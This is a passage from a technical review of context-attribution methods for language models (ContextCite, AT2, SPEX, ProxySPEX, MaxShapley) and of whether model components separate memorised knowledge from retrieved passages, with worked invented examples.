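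The text a model has already written in its response can also act as a cue. Suppose a passage lists the first nine kings of Nepal, and the model repeats the list before naming Birendra as the tenth. When ContextCite removes the passage to explain the name, the list stays in the response and can still help the model recall the name. The passage therefore gets a low score, even though the model might not have written the list without it. This is a realistic risk, because Gekhman and colleagues found that related facts in a model's own reasoning can help it answer.

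Attributing the whole response at once avoids this, because the probability then includes the sentences that repeat the list, but the score no longer refers to one statement. Another option is to remove the passage, let the model write a new response and check whether the statement still appears.

### Whether a low score means that the model used its memory

ContextCite scores can't establish whether a model answered from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to attribute a statement to no part of the context if the model took it from pre-training, but a model can use its memory and still produce a high score, for example when a passage in the context cues it to recall a fact. Low scores can also have causes other than memory, so they aren't enough to flag a response as memorised.

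In one of the ContextCite paper's randomly chosen examples, Llama-3-8B is given a Wikipedia article and asked which political party Sir Robert William Askin represented. It correctly names the Liberal Party of Australia. The researchers had kept only questions that could be answered from the article, yet the highest-scoring sentence scored 0.0391, the next 0.0127, and the third zero. Together, the top two sentences raise the odds of the response by only about 5%. The top sentence in a news summary example from the same appendix scored 34.3.

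The low scores could mean that the model answered from memory or that the article repeats the answer. Memory is plausible because Askin was a prominent Australian politician. The second-ranked sentence, about motorways and slum clearance in Sydney, also looks irrelevant, and its score is so small that it may be noise. However, if several sentences are each enough for the answer, they all get low scores even if the model knows nothing about Askin. An article about a party politician is likely to mention his party many times, and the third-ranked extract refers to "Askin and the Liberals".

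Suppose that nine sentences each suffice for the answer, and that removing all nine would lower the answer's logit by 10, taking its probability from 99.3% to 0.7%. The formula for k passages would give each sentence a weight of 10/256, or 0.039, before the LASSO penalty. ContextCite might not detect even that, because a random ablation removes all nine sentences only once in 512 times. With 256 ablations, the largest number in the paper's tests, there is about a 61% chance that none removes all nine, in which case all nine would appear to have no effect.

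A closed-book prompt would help to decide between these explanations. If the model could not name the party without the article, the low scores would probably come from repetition, or from the article acting as a cue in many places. If it could, its memory would be enough to produce the answer, but the article might be enough too. The low scores would correctly predict the effect of removing a sentence, but would not show which source the model used.

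Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the inference on many answers using the substitution test described earlier. They changed a value, often a year, throughout the retrieved passages, then labelled a claim "memory" if the model kept the original value and "context" if it gave the new one. For Qwen2.5-7B, they labelled 35 of 426 claims "memory".

They then used AUROC to measure how well attribution scores separated the two groups. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more memory-like than a randomly chosen claim from the context, so guessing gives 0.5.

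| Method | AUROC | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 64 ablations | 0.507 | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Leave-one-out, largest effect | 0.541–0.667 | Six |
| Removing the whole context | 0.619–0.751 | Six |
| Change at the disputed value when the context is removed | 0.697–0.877 | Six |

ContextCite did no better than guessing, but the test included only 35 claims from memory, so the confidence interval is wide (0.413 to 0.605). Abbas and colleagues attribute the weak results for removal methods to redundancy, where the same information is in more than one passage or in both a passage and the model's memory.

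Their labels need care, however, because a substitution can create a conflict that the original prompt did not contain. ContextCite would correctly give a low score to a claim that the passage and memory both supported, but the test labels it "context" if the model follows the altered passage. The result therefore shows that ContextCite's estimates are poor evidence of which source the model would follow if the two conflicted, not that the estimates are wrong.

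Even the best signal in the table mostly reflects what the model has memorised. A model was more likely to rely on memory when it had memorised the answer, but far from certain to do so. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without context for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them.

### Uses that do not need the separation

For many practical purposes, b + d is the right quantity. A developer who wants to know whether deleting a passage will stop a bad answer needs to predict the effect in their own model, given the facts it has memorised. Subtracting d would make that prediction worse. Someone looking for a planted instruction also does not need to know how it would affect a different model.

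The same is true of pruning, which means keeping only the highest-scoring text and asking the question again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this improved Llama-3-8B's answers on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, where much of the context is irrelevant. A sentence that helps the model recall something useful is worth keeping even if it doesn't contain the answer.

Averaging over passages can also help when two sentences are each enough for an answer. Leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, so a program that pruned the context by those scores could discard both and lose the answer. ContextCite gives each sentence half the effect and would probably keep them. It is less suited to predicting the result of deleting one sentence from the full context, because that deletion removes the whole effect when the model needs both sentences and none of it when either is enough. Repeating a planted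 instruction across many passages might also lower the score of each copy, but the paper's tests use one inserted instruction and do not cover this case.

One of the paper's applications depends on whether the context supplies an answer or only cues it. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B the top-scoring text for an answer and asked whether the answer followed from it. The model's judgements predicted whether the answer was correct better than when it was given the whole context. But a cue can score highly without containing the answer. If the model judges the list of nine kings strictly, it should conclude that "Birendra" does not follow, which would make a correct answer look doubtful. The check tests whether the influential text supports the answer, which is only indirect evidence that the answer is true.

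### Whether AttriBoT and AT2 share these limits

AttriBoT is a set of shortcuts for calculating leave-one-out scores, which normally require the model to process the prompt once for every passage. Together they make the calculation more than 300 times faster. For the same computing time, AttriBoT matches leave-one-out scores more closely than ContextCite does. But ContextCite estimates a different quantity, so this comparison doesn't show which method explains an answer better.

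AttriBoT also misses duplicate passages because it aims to reproduce leave-one-out scores. One of its shortcuts scores whole paragraphs first and then examines sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs, assuming that the sentence scores add up to roughly the paragraph score. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the summed sentence scores and the paragraph scores on HotpotQA, but a high correlation does not show that the two are roughly equal. If every relevant paragraph contained two sentences that the model needed jointly, the sums would all be double the paragraph scores, and the correlation would still be perfect. The shortcut does help when a paragraph states a fact twice, because removing the whole paragraph reveals that fact's effect.

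AttriBoT also leaves the model's knowledge fixed, unless it uses the shortcut that replaces a large model with a smaller one from the same family. The smaller model then calculates how each passage affects the probability of the large model's response. On HotpotQA, scores from Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.88 to 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model.

A small model may lack facts that the large one has stored, and its score is then closer to b than to b + d. In the invented supply table the score would change little, from 5.76 to 6.79, but it would fall from 3.58 to 0.70 for the cue and rise from 1.21 to 6.79 for redundancy. A high correlation between the two models' scores on questions that the context can answer is therefore weak evidence that the small model can safely replace the large one for cues. The gap between their scores does not measure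 d, because the models also differ in how well they extract information from the context.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which scores passages without new ablations for each response. As a model generates text, each of its many attention heads computes weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to that head's output. AT2 learns one coefficient per head, then scores a passage by multiplying the attention it receives from each head by that head's coefficient and adding the results. Training took 32 ablations for each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one run.

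On the same two kinds of test, AT2 performed about as well as a ContextCite-style surrogate fitted separately to each response. Pruning HotpotQA contexts with AT2 also improved answers more than pruning them with a 32-ablation surrogate. AT2 gets its scores from a different source than ContextCite does, but it still predicts the effect of an ablation by adding up the scores of the remaining passages, so it cannot represent the interaction between two passages that the model needs together or that duplicate each other.

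AT2 also shares the other limit, because it learns its coefficients from ablations of the context in a model with fixed weights. It provides even less information about memory than ContextCite, because its training maximises the correlation between predicted and actual logits, and adding a constant to every prediction does not change that correlation. AT2 therefore never estimates the closed-book level that ContextCite computes and discards.

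AT2 can partly account for earlier text in the response. In one set of tests, it scored the sentences of a model's reasoning along with those of the context. If the reasoning contained the list of nine kings, AT2 could give the list a high score for the name that follows. A second round of attribution, applied to the list, would then be needed to find out whether the list came from a passage or from the weights.

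## Methods that estimate interactions between passages

ContextCite's formula has no term for two passages acting together, so the obvious remedy is to add one. Let x₁ be 1 if the first passage is in the prompt and 0 if not, and define x₂ in the same way for the second. The surrogate model for the logit then becomes

g = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂.

The product x₁x₂ is 1 only when both passages are present, so β₁₂ can represent an effect that neither passage has alone. Larger groups of passages need products of three or more variables, which is difficult in a long context because the number of possible groups is enormous.

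### Three measures of a joint effect

The Möbius coefficient of a set of passages is what the set adds beyond the contributions of all its smaller subsets. If g(T) is the logit when only the passages in T are present, and |S| is the number of passages in S, then

I(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × g(T).

For a pair of passages, the Möbius coefficient is g(both) − g(first only) − g(second only) + g(neither). It has the same form as the interaction contrast, with a second passage in place of the stored fact. The coefficients β in the surrogate above are Möbius coefficients.

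In the earlier example, the logit is 3 when the model can produce the answer reliably and −3 when it can't. If the model needs both passages, the coefficient of the pair is 3 − (−3) − (−3) + (−3) = 6. If either passage is enough, the coefficient is 3 − 3 − 3 + (−3) = −6. The pair's coefficient therefore distinguishes the two cases, whereas ContextCite gives each passage a weight of 3 in both.

The Fourier coefficient compares averages over all the possible selections of passages. For a non-empty set T,

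F(T) = ½ × (average logit when an even number of the passages in T are present − average logit when an odd number are).

For a single passage, the Fourier coefficient is the average logit without the passage minus the average logit with it, divided by two. Multiplying this by −2 gives the ContextCite weight, apart from the effect of the LASSO penalty. The squares of the Fourier coefficients add up to the variance of the logit. In the example, the two passages and the pair each have a coefficient of size 1.5, so the pair accounts for a third of the variance, which is the third that the linear formula did not explain.

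The Shapley interaction index of a set of passages is the set's Möbius coefficient plus a fraction of the coefficient of every larger set that contains it. The fraction is a half if the larger set has one extra passage, a third if it has two, and so on. For a single passage, the index is the ordinary Shapley value.

| Measure | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient of each passage | 0 | 6 |
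| Möbius coefficient of the pair | 6 | −6 |
| Fourier coefficient of each passage | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Fourier coefficient of the pair | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Shapley value of each passage | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley interaction index of the pair | 6 | −6 |

With more than two passages, the measures can give different values. If three passages have an effect only when all three are present, the Möbius coefficient of each pair is 0, but its Shapley interaction index is 3, half the effect of the trio. A high index for a pair therefore doesn't prove that those two passages suffice.

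Möbius coefficients are the easiest to interpret but the hardest to estimate, because the coefficient of five passages adds and subtracts 32 outputs, and the errors in those outputs accumulate. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates Fourier coefficients, which average the outputs and so keep small errors small. It then converts them into whichever measure the user wants.

### Why a program can't list every interaction

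A context of 100 passages contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 trios, 3.9 million groups of four and 75 million groups of five. A regression with all of these would have about 79 million terms. LASSO needs a column of data for each term, so with 25,000 ablations the table would have about 2 trillion entries. If the groups can be of any size, there are 2^100 of them, or about 10^30.

According to Kang and colleagues, programs for estimating interactions before SPEX went through every group of inputs up to a chosen size and could handle only about 20 inputs. SPEX avoids this by relying on sparsity, meaning that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and most of these involve few passages. On the longest HotpotQA contexts tested, which had 64 to 127 sentences, SPEX used an average of 73 coefficients.

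### How SPEX finds the large interactions

ContextCite chooses which passages to remove at random. SPEX chooses them so that a large interaction leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs.

SPEX varies which passages are in the prompt as if with eight switches, each wired to a random half of the passages. Flipping a switch removes its passages that are in the prompt and restores those that are out, so a passage wired to two flipped switches returns to its original state. SPEX runs the model on all 2^8 = 256 settings of the switches. From the outputs it calculates 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of a different batch of interactions. Because few coefficients are large, many of the totals contain only one large coefficient.

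To identify which passages that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the 256 runs after toggling a further group of passages. An interaction's contribution changes sign only if the group contains an odd number of the interaction's passages. Repeating this with 40 different groups gives a sequence of 40 signs that depends on which passages are in the interaction.

The smaller coefficients in the same total can make some of these signs wrong. Engineers have the same problem when interference corrupts a digital message, and they solve it with error-correcting codes, which keep valid messages so different from each other that a receiver can repair a few errors. SPEX takes its 40 groups from such a code. In the basic version, it can identify an interaction if the number of wrong signs plus the number of passages in the interaction is no more than a limit t, which Kang and colleagues set to 5.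 A pair can therefore tolerate three wrong signs, while a group of five can tolerate none. (A refined version gives less weight to doubtful signs and can sometimes do better.)

SPEX uses three independently wired sets of switches because two large coefficients that fall into the same total in one set will probably fall into different totals in another. Once it identifies an interaction, it subtracts the interaction's contribution from all the totals and searches again.

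The approximate number of model calls is C × 2^b × t × log₂ n, where C is the number of sets of switches, b is the number of switches in each and n is the number of passages. For 100 passages,

3 × 2^8 × 5 × log₂ 100 = 3 × 256 × 5 × 6.64 ≈ 25,500.

The actual number of calls is 31,488 (3 × 256 × 41), because the code comes only in certain lengths and each set also needs one round without toggling. ContextCite often uses 32. At a tenth of a second per call, SPEX would take about 52 minutes to explain one answer and ContextCite about three seconds, although both can run their calls in parallel. Reducing b to 4 lowers the number of calls to 1,968 but leaves fewer totals to separate the interactions.

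### How much SPEX improves the fit

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 100 HotpotQA questions with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, treating each sentence of the context as a passage. They replaced removed sentences with a placeholder, then used each surrogate to predict the outcomes of 10,000 new random removals. The table gives the R-squared of these predictions. The linear surrogate is close to ContextCite's. The middle column shows results for a surrogate that includes every group of sentences up to the largest size they could compute.

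| Sentences | Linear | All groups up to a fixed size | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.84 (groups of up to 4) | 0.87 |
| 16–31 | 0.49 | 0.72 (up to 3) | 0.67 |
| 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 (up to 2) | 0.57 |
| 64–127 | 0.53 | not computed | 0.63 |

The linear surrogate leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so interactions clearly matter for these questions. But for contexts of 16 to 63 sentences, listing all the pairs or trios worked slightly better than SPEX, and Kang and colleagues recommend fitting the full list when the context is short enough. On the longest contexts, SPEX explained 10 of the 47 percentage points of variation that the linear surrogate had missed, but it required roughly a thousand times as much computation as a typical ContextCite run.

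HotpotQA also marks the sentences that people consider necessary for each answer. Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions for each question and calculated the share of marked sentences in each interaction. Regardless of the number of ablations, SPEX scored higher than two methods that list all groups of up to three sentences. In one context of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between the three marked sentences.

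This is a weaker test of interactions than it seems, because a single marked sentence counts as an "interaction" of size one and gets a perfect score. Another weakness is that the marked sentences are the ones that support the answer, but the model may have used others.

SPEX fails if many coefficients are large, which can happen when the context repeats a fact. Suppose that any one of nine sentences is enough for an answer. Besides the overall average, there are then 511 Fourier coefficients, all equally small. Of these, 130 involve more than five sentences each, so SPEX cannot identify them with t set to 5. SPEX would therefore probably also fail in the case where ContextCite failed.

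### ProxySPEX

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of calls by using a second regularity. When a group of inputs has a large Fourier coefficient, most of the groups formed by leaving out one member usually do too. In samples from two tasks, rating the sentiment of film reviews and matching captions to images, an average of more than 80% of these smaller groups had large coefficients.

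The two-passage example shows why this might be common. Whether the model needs both passages or only one of them, the single passages have Fourier coefficients as large as the pair's, so a search that starts with single passages will find signs of the pair. A passage that reverses another's effect but has no average effect of its own would be an exception, but such passages are probably rare in retrieved text.

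ProxySPEX returns to random removals and fits decision trees to the outputs. Each tree predicts the logit by checking whether one passage is present, then another, with each check depending on the previous result. A branch that checks two passages can represent their joint effect. The program adds many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, then calculates the Fourier coefficients of the combined trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the fit on the sentiment and caption tasks.

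On those tasks, ProxySPEX matched the fit of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. If the same reduction held for 100 passages, ProxySPEX would need about 3,000 calls. Butler and colleagues tested the methods with between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n calls, which is 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 passages. In this range, ProxySPEX fitted the outputs better than LASSO, which stopped improving as the number of calls grew. SPEX became competitive with LASSO only at the higher call counts.

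This makes it practical to estimate interactions for an important answer, but hardly for every answer a system gives. A user limited to a few hundred calls would do better to find the highest-scoring passages with ContextCite and then test every combination of them.

### The altered trolley puzzle

Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a case that appears to involve memory. In the well-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and someone must decide whether to pull a lever to divert it towards one other person. In their version, the trolley is heading away from five people tied to the track. The reader is near a lever that can switch the trolley's direction, but hasn't stretched, so pulling it may cause physical strain. The model must judge whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true or false.

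The statement is true, because nobody is in danger and pulling the lever might put the five people at risk. GPT-4o mini answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

To find out why, the researchers replaced words of the story with placeholders and measured how strongly the model favoured "true" over "false". According to SHAP, which scores words individually, the two occurrences of "trolley" pushed the model most towards the wrong answer. SPEX identified a joint effect in the same direction from "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle.

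The joint effect makes this explanation plausible because the words are distinctive only in combination. Many texts mention a lever, but few mention both trolleys and pulling a lever without discussing the trolley problem. The words also push the model towards the answer that many people give to the original problem, even though the altered story gives no reason for it. If this explanation is right, the words act as a cue, although they appear in the question rather than in a retrieved passage.

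Part of the joint effect may instead come from sensible reading of incomplete text. SPEX removes words at random, so "away" is missing from about half of the shortened stories. A reader who sees a runaway trolley, five people tied to a track and a lever could reasonably want to pull the lever, even without having heard of the puzzle. Keeping "away" in every version would remove this problem.

A second model, Llama 3.2 3B, was right only 11.8% of the time, but its largest interactions involved different words from the first model's, including "you haven't yet" from the final sentence. Deleting that sentence raised its accuracy to 20.8%. The two models may make the same mistake for different reasons, or SPEX may pick out different parts of the same association.

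An easy further test would be to tell the same story with a runaway cart and a handle, or in another setting that is not in the original puzzle. If the model then answers correctly, the familiar words were probably causing the error. The investigator should also reverse the cart's direction and see whether the answer changes, to check that the model is using the details of the new setting.

Confirming that memory causes the error would require varying what the model knows. One could invent a new puzzle, train one copy of a model on it and another on unrelated puzzles, and then give both copies an altered version of the new puzzle. If memory is the cause, the error and the joint effect of the distinctive words should both appear only in the copy trained on the original puzzle.

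### Sharing credit between retrieved documents

Shapley values appeal to people who want to pay publishers for the documents that contribute to an answer. Calculating them exactly requires generating and judging an answer for every subset of the documents, which is 64 answers for six documents and more than a million for 20.

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) avoids this by not rerunning the answering model. A second language model divides the answer into key points and scores how well each document supports each point. The value of a set of documents for a point is the score of the best document in the set, and the total value is a weighted sum over the points. This rule lets a program calculate exact Shapley values by sorting the scores.

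Suppose three documents score 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 on a point. All three cover the first 0.3, so each gets 0.1. The two better documents split the remaining 0.6, for a total of 0.4 each. Leave-one-out would give all three zero, because removing any one of them still leaves a document that scores 0.9.

On Musique, the method used 5.4% of the tokens needed for full Shapley values. Its top-ranked documents overlapped closely with those people had marked as relevant, scoring 0.88 out of 1. Patel and colleagues also found that judging whole answers was unreliable. Two answers with the same meaning received average scores of 0.3 and 1.0. This inconsistency adds noise to any method that compares regenerated answers.

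The rule assumes how documents interact instead of measuring it. For two documents, the Möbius coefficient of the pair is always minus the smaller score, so the rule always treats documents that support the same point as redundant. If the point follows only from two documents read together, each may get a low score, and the rule cannot represent that they are sufficient together.

MaxShapley also measures support, while full Shapley values measure what the documents did to the answer. Patel and colleagues subtract the quality of the answer given without documents from their full version, so the documents share only the improvement over memory. The earlier invented tables show how much this matters, if the probability of the answer stands in for its quality:

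| Pattern | Credit from rerunning the model | Credit from scoring support |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: the model already knows the answer | 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 | High, because the document states the answer |
| Cue: the document only triggers recall | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | Low, because the document does not state it |

A publisher might prefer either rule, depending on what its documents contain. Users can't tell from either rule how much of the answer came from the model's memory.

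### What duplicates do to attribution

Search systems often return the same text more than once. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman, 2026) tested whether this affects the answer. The study gave four models up to five documents for each of 1,900 questions about fictional events. Each document was enough for GPT-4o to answer the question correctly. Adding exact copies made almost no difference. Llama-3.1-8B answered 72.6% of questions correctly with one document, 72.1% with five copies of it, and 87.8% with five documents of different kinds, such as a news report and a blog post.

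The answers barely change when a document is copied, but the scores do. The table combines those measured accuracies with the credit each copy would get if any one copy were enough for the answer:

| Copies | Accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B | ContextCite weight of each copy | Leave-one-out score of each copy | Shapley value of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
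| 3 | 72.3% | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 72.1% | 1/16 | 0 | 1/5 |

Only the Shapley values still add up to the whole effect. This creates a problem if publishers are paid according to their credit, because a publisher can increase its share by posting duplicates. If two publishers each supply one equally good document, each gets half of the credit, but if one of them posts three copies, it gets three quarters.

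Merging duplicates before scoring would solve most of this problem. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) removes whole clusters of evidence and measures how much the regenerated answer changes, so copies in the same cluster are removed together. The method then scales these changes to add up to one, however small they are. If the model already knew the answer, the resulting shares could make the documents look more important than they were.

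Ross and colleagues cite an experiment from *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) in which duplicating a passage left correctness unchanged but shifted the model's attribution of its answer. Qwen-3 8B answered 58.5% of 200 HotpotQA questions correctly with or without a duplicate. The attribution was the model's own report of which passages it had used. Listing both the original and its copy would change that report even if the model used no new information, so the shift is not evidence of a change in what caused the answer.

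Jain and Vedam also removed two supporting passages, separately and then together, for 51 questions. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. The score fell by 0.205 and 0.186 for the single removals and by 0.493 for both. The contrast is 0.205 + 0.186 − 0.493 = −0.102, and a negative value means that the passages partly duplicated each other. For 13.7% of the questions, the answer survived either removal but not both, so either passage was enough. Jain and Vedam interpret the larger joint drop as a sign that the passages were jointly necessary, but if the model had needed both, removing one would have done as much damage as removing two.

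Ross and colleagues chose fictional events because, with a real fact, they saw no way to separate what the model had memorised from what the documents contributed to the probability of an answer. Without documents, their models answered at most 4% of the questions correctly. The results therefore describe models that have not memorised the fact (the left-hand column of the two-by-two table). Duplicates may have a different effect when the model has a memory that agrees or disagrees with them.

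### Labelling interactions as memory or reasoning

Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, try to separate memory from context by sorting interactions between the words of a prompt. They divide the prompt into a premise and a question. In one example, the premise is that Caren works at a school as a teacher, and the model has to complete a sentence by giving the job of Emily, Caren's colleague.

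They calculate two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction has an effect only when all of its words are present, and an OR interaction has an effect when any of them is. The OR type describes duplicates economically, since one term can represent nine interchangeable words where SPEX would need 511. The researchers then divide each interaction into three parts:

- The foundational memorisation effect is the interaction when the model sees only the question.
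- The in-context reasoning effect is the average interaction over ten logically equivalent prompts with the premise, minus the interaction with the question alone.
- The chaotic memorisation effect is the interaction in the actual prompt minus the average over the equivalent prompts.

The equivalent prompts add irrelevant details, rephrase the premise or change the names. The three parts add up to the interaction in the actual prompt, and the researchers report each part's share of the total strength:

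| Model | Foundational memorisation | In-context reasoning | Chaotic memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 53.5% | 39.1% | 7.4% |
| LLaMA-7B | 49.6% | 42.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.0% | 45.2% | 7.8% |

The method adds up effects regardless of sign, so its figures for memorisation and reasoning are not shares of the answer. If the question alone produces an effect of +5 and the premise cancels it, the method counts 5 units of memorisation and 5 of reasoning, although the net effect is zero. Lou and colleagues found that the premise often cancelled effects produced by the question alone, particularly those involving many words.

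The labels assume that the model can answer the question only by reasoning from the premise, as the researchers openly state. This is reasonable for Emily's job, because she is invented, but false for a cue, which helps the model recall a stored fact. In the Nepalese example, the list of nine kings raises the logit of "Birendra" by 3.58. Under their definition, the whole increase would count as in-context reasoning because it appears only when the list does, but 2.88 of it depends on the stored fact. A closed-book prompt shows only what the model recalls without help, so anything it recalls with help is also labelled in-context reasoning.

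Changing the names causes a related difficulty, because the method treats names as interchangeable, which works only if the model knows nothing about the people. In another of their examples, the words "Emily" and "plays" led the model to answer "piano", but when they replaced Emily with Joshua Bell, a famous violinist, it answered "violin". This is good evidence that a name can bring out a memorised association and that prompts with different names are not always equivalent. If an investigator renamed the kings of Nepal, the cue would disappear, and the method could record its effect as chaotic memorisation.

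The three categories reasonably describe how the output responds to the premise, the question and irrelevant wording. To justify calling one of them memorisation, the researchers would have to show that this effect shrinks in a model that lacks the relevant knowledge and that the reasoning effect does not, and they cannot show either by varying the prompt.

### Adding the stored fact to the surrogate

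SPEX, ProxySPEX, the Shapley methods and the method of Lou and colleagues all keep the weights fixed, so they can at best represent interactions between passages, not between a passage and memory. The question about the actress from *Claudine's Return* shows how misleading a perfect analysis of the passages could be. Suppose passage A names the actress, and passage B lists who played which role in the television series. These are invented logits:

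| Passages present | Model does not know the role | Model knows the role |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | −3 |
| A only | −3 | 3 |
| B only | −3 | −3 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 |

In the model that knows the role, the Möbius coefficient is 6 for A, 0 for B and 0 for the pair. A doesn't mention the role, but an investigator would conclude from these coefficients that A supplies the answer and that the passages don't interact. In the other model, neither passage has an effect alone, and the pair has a coefficient of 6. Even the interaction between two passages can therefore depend on what the model has memorised.

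The remedy is to treat the stored fact as one more factor, K, that the investigator can switch on or off. The Möbius coefficients that include it follow directly from the definition:

I(S and K) = I(S) in the model with the fact − I(S) in the model without it.

Here, the coefficient of A and K is 6 − 0 = 6, because the name and the memorised role together give the answer. The coefficient of A, B and K is 0 − 6 = −6, because B and the memorised role are substitutes once A is present. For a single passage, the same subtraction gives the interaction contrast in logits.

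Adding K to 100 passages would require few or no extra model calls. Each removal pattern would specify which version of the model to run as well as which passages to include. SPEX needs 31,488 calls for anything from 93 to 215 inputs, so its total would not change. With ProxySPEX, the largest budget would rise from about 5,315 calls to 5,380. Butler and colleagues have already used the method on factors other than text, including training images and attention heads, but they studied these separately from the passages in a prompt.

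For most investigations, a much smaller design should be enough:

1. Run ContextCite with 32 ablations on each version of the model. A cue may score highly only in the version that has the fact, while a passage that merely repeats the fact may score highly only in the version that lacks it.
2. Merge duplicates and choose the four passages that score highest in either version.
3. Test all 2^5 = 32 combinations of the four passages and the fact, leaving the rest of the context unchanged.

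This takes 96 calls and gives every interaction between the chosen factors, though it can miss a passage that scores low in both versions.

Producing the second version of the model takes most of the effort. The methods described earlier can provide one, but any side effect of training or unlearning will look like an effect of K. A control question about a different fact helps to detect such side effects. If both versions store that fact equally well, switching between them should not change how passages affect the answer. Studying several stored facts would be harder. Three facts, each present or absent, have eight combinations, and each combination needs its own version of the model unless the investigator can switch the facts separately, for example with adapters.

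If the investigator can't obtain a second version, K can vary only between questions. Because the passages also differ between questions, there is no common set to switch on and off. The investigator can still choose one type of passage, such as a list of an office's previous holders, and estimate a single contrast over many questions.

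## Whether the model's internal components separate context from memory

Most of the methods so far compare a model's outputs under different prompts and pay little attention to how the model computes them. If some components only processed the prompt and others only retrieved stored facts, researchers could measure the two directly, without needing a second version of the model.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the current token's list, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list, and the model computes its scores for the next token from the last token's final list.

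To test a component's role, an investigator can disable it, usually by setting its output to zero, and see how the answer's probability changes. In patching, a more specific test, the investigator saves the component's output during one run and inserts it into a run on a different prompt. If the answer shifts towards the first run's answer, the component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

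### Heads that read and heads that recall

The best evidence for a split comes from Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*. They studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using questions with passages that give a false answer. A technique that traces an answer's score back through the network told them how much each attention head contributed. They then gave each head a score:

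score = average contribution to the passage's answer, with the passage − average contribution to the correct answer, closed-book.

They labelled the 100 heads with the highest scores "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest "parametric heads". To check the labels, they disabled heads in Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many answers it still got right. Disabling 20 heads of the type a setting should depend on lowered the number of correct answers by 14–64%, depending on the questions, and disabling all 100 lowered it by 44–69%. Disabling random heads had little effect. The same heads also mattered on a second set of questions that had not been used to choose them.

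Removing the parametric heads had little effect when the model had a passage, though the model followed false passages slightly more often. Both results would be expected if separate heads handled context and memory. But removing the in-context heads also made closed-book answers, which the model gives without a passage, noticeably worse. Kahardipraja and colleagues suggest that these heads also process the question and its instructions. If so, removing them doesn't remove the influence of context alone, and deleting the passage is a better way to do that.

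The scoring may also overstate how cleanly the heads divide. A head that contributes equally in both settings scores zero, just like a head that does nothing, so heads that serve both sources equally appear in neither list. A fixed list may also be too simple for longer answers. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) argues that such lists miss how the heads' roles change as the model generates text.

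### Feed-forward layers and wrong memories

Many researchers think that feed-forward layers hold most of a model's stored facts. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of neurons active in each of these layers while LLaMA3-8B produced answers. In layers 20 to 29, the share was higher when the answer conflicted with the retrieved passage than when it agreed. Suppressing the layers where this difference was largest made conflicting answers less likely, so the link between neuron activity and conflicting answers is at least partly causal.

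However, this compares two groups of memorised answers rather than memory with context. Each answer in the dataset is the one the model gave most often when asked without a passage, and the label records whether that answer agrees with a passage. The extra activity may therefore be a sign of wrong memories rather than of memory in general.

Huang and colleagues then built a method that disables eight of these feed-forward layers and trains the model to use the passages it is given. Either step alone gave most of the benefit. Averaged over six sets of questions, the original model gave its memorised answer about 10.9% of the time, compared with 7.01% after training alone, 6.32% after disabling the layers alone and 6.18% after both. Disabling attention layers instead, with the same training, gave 6.81%, so the choice of component made little difference.

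Their most informative test uses suppression without the training, on questions where the model's memory was wrong. It measures the perplexity of the correct answer, which is lower when the model finds the answer more probable:

| Perplexity of the correct answer | Layers suppressed | Layers intact |
|---|---|---|
| Passage absent | 261.89 | 28.44 |
| Passage present | 46.89 | 7.35 |

If these layers held only the wrong memory, suppressing them should have made the correct answer in the passage easier to produce. Instead, its perplexity rose more than sixfold. The model's answers also became less similar both to its memorised answers (from 0.63 to 0.49) and to the answers in the passages (from 0.81 to 0.63). The layers therefore probably do something else that the model needs, such as interpreting the passage or producing fluent text. (By another of the paper's measures, suppression alone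 made responses match the passage more often, in about 68.6% of cases instead of 63.4%. The two results are hard to reconcile, because they should describe the same model.)

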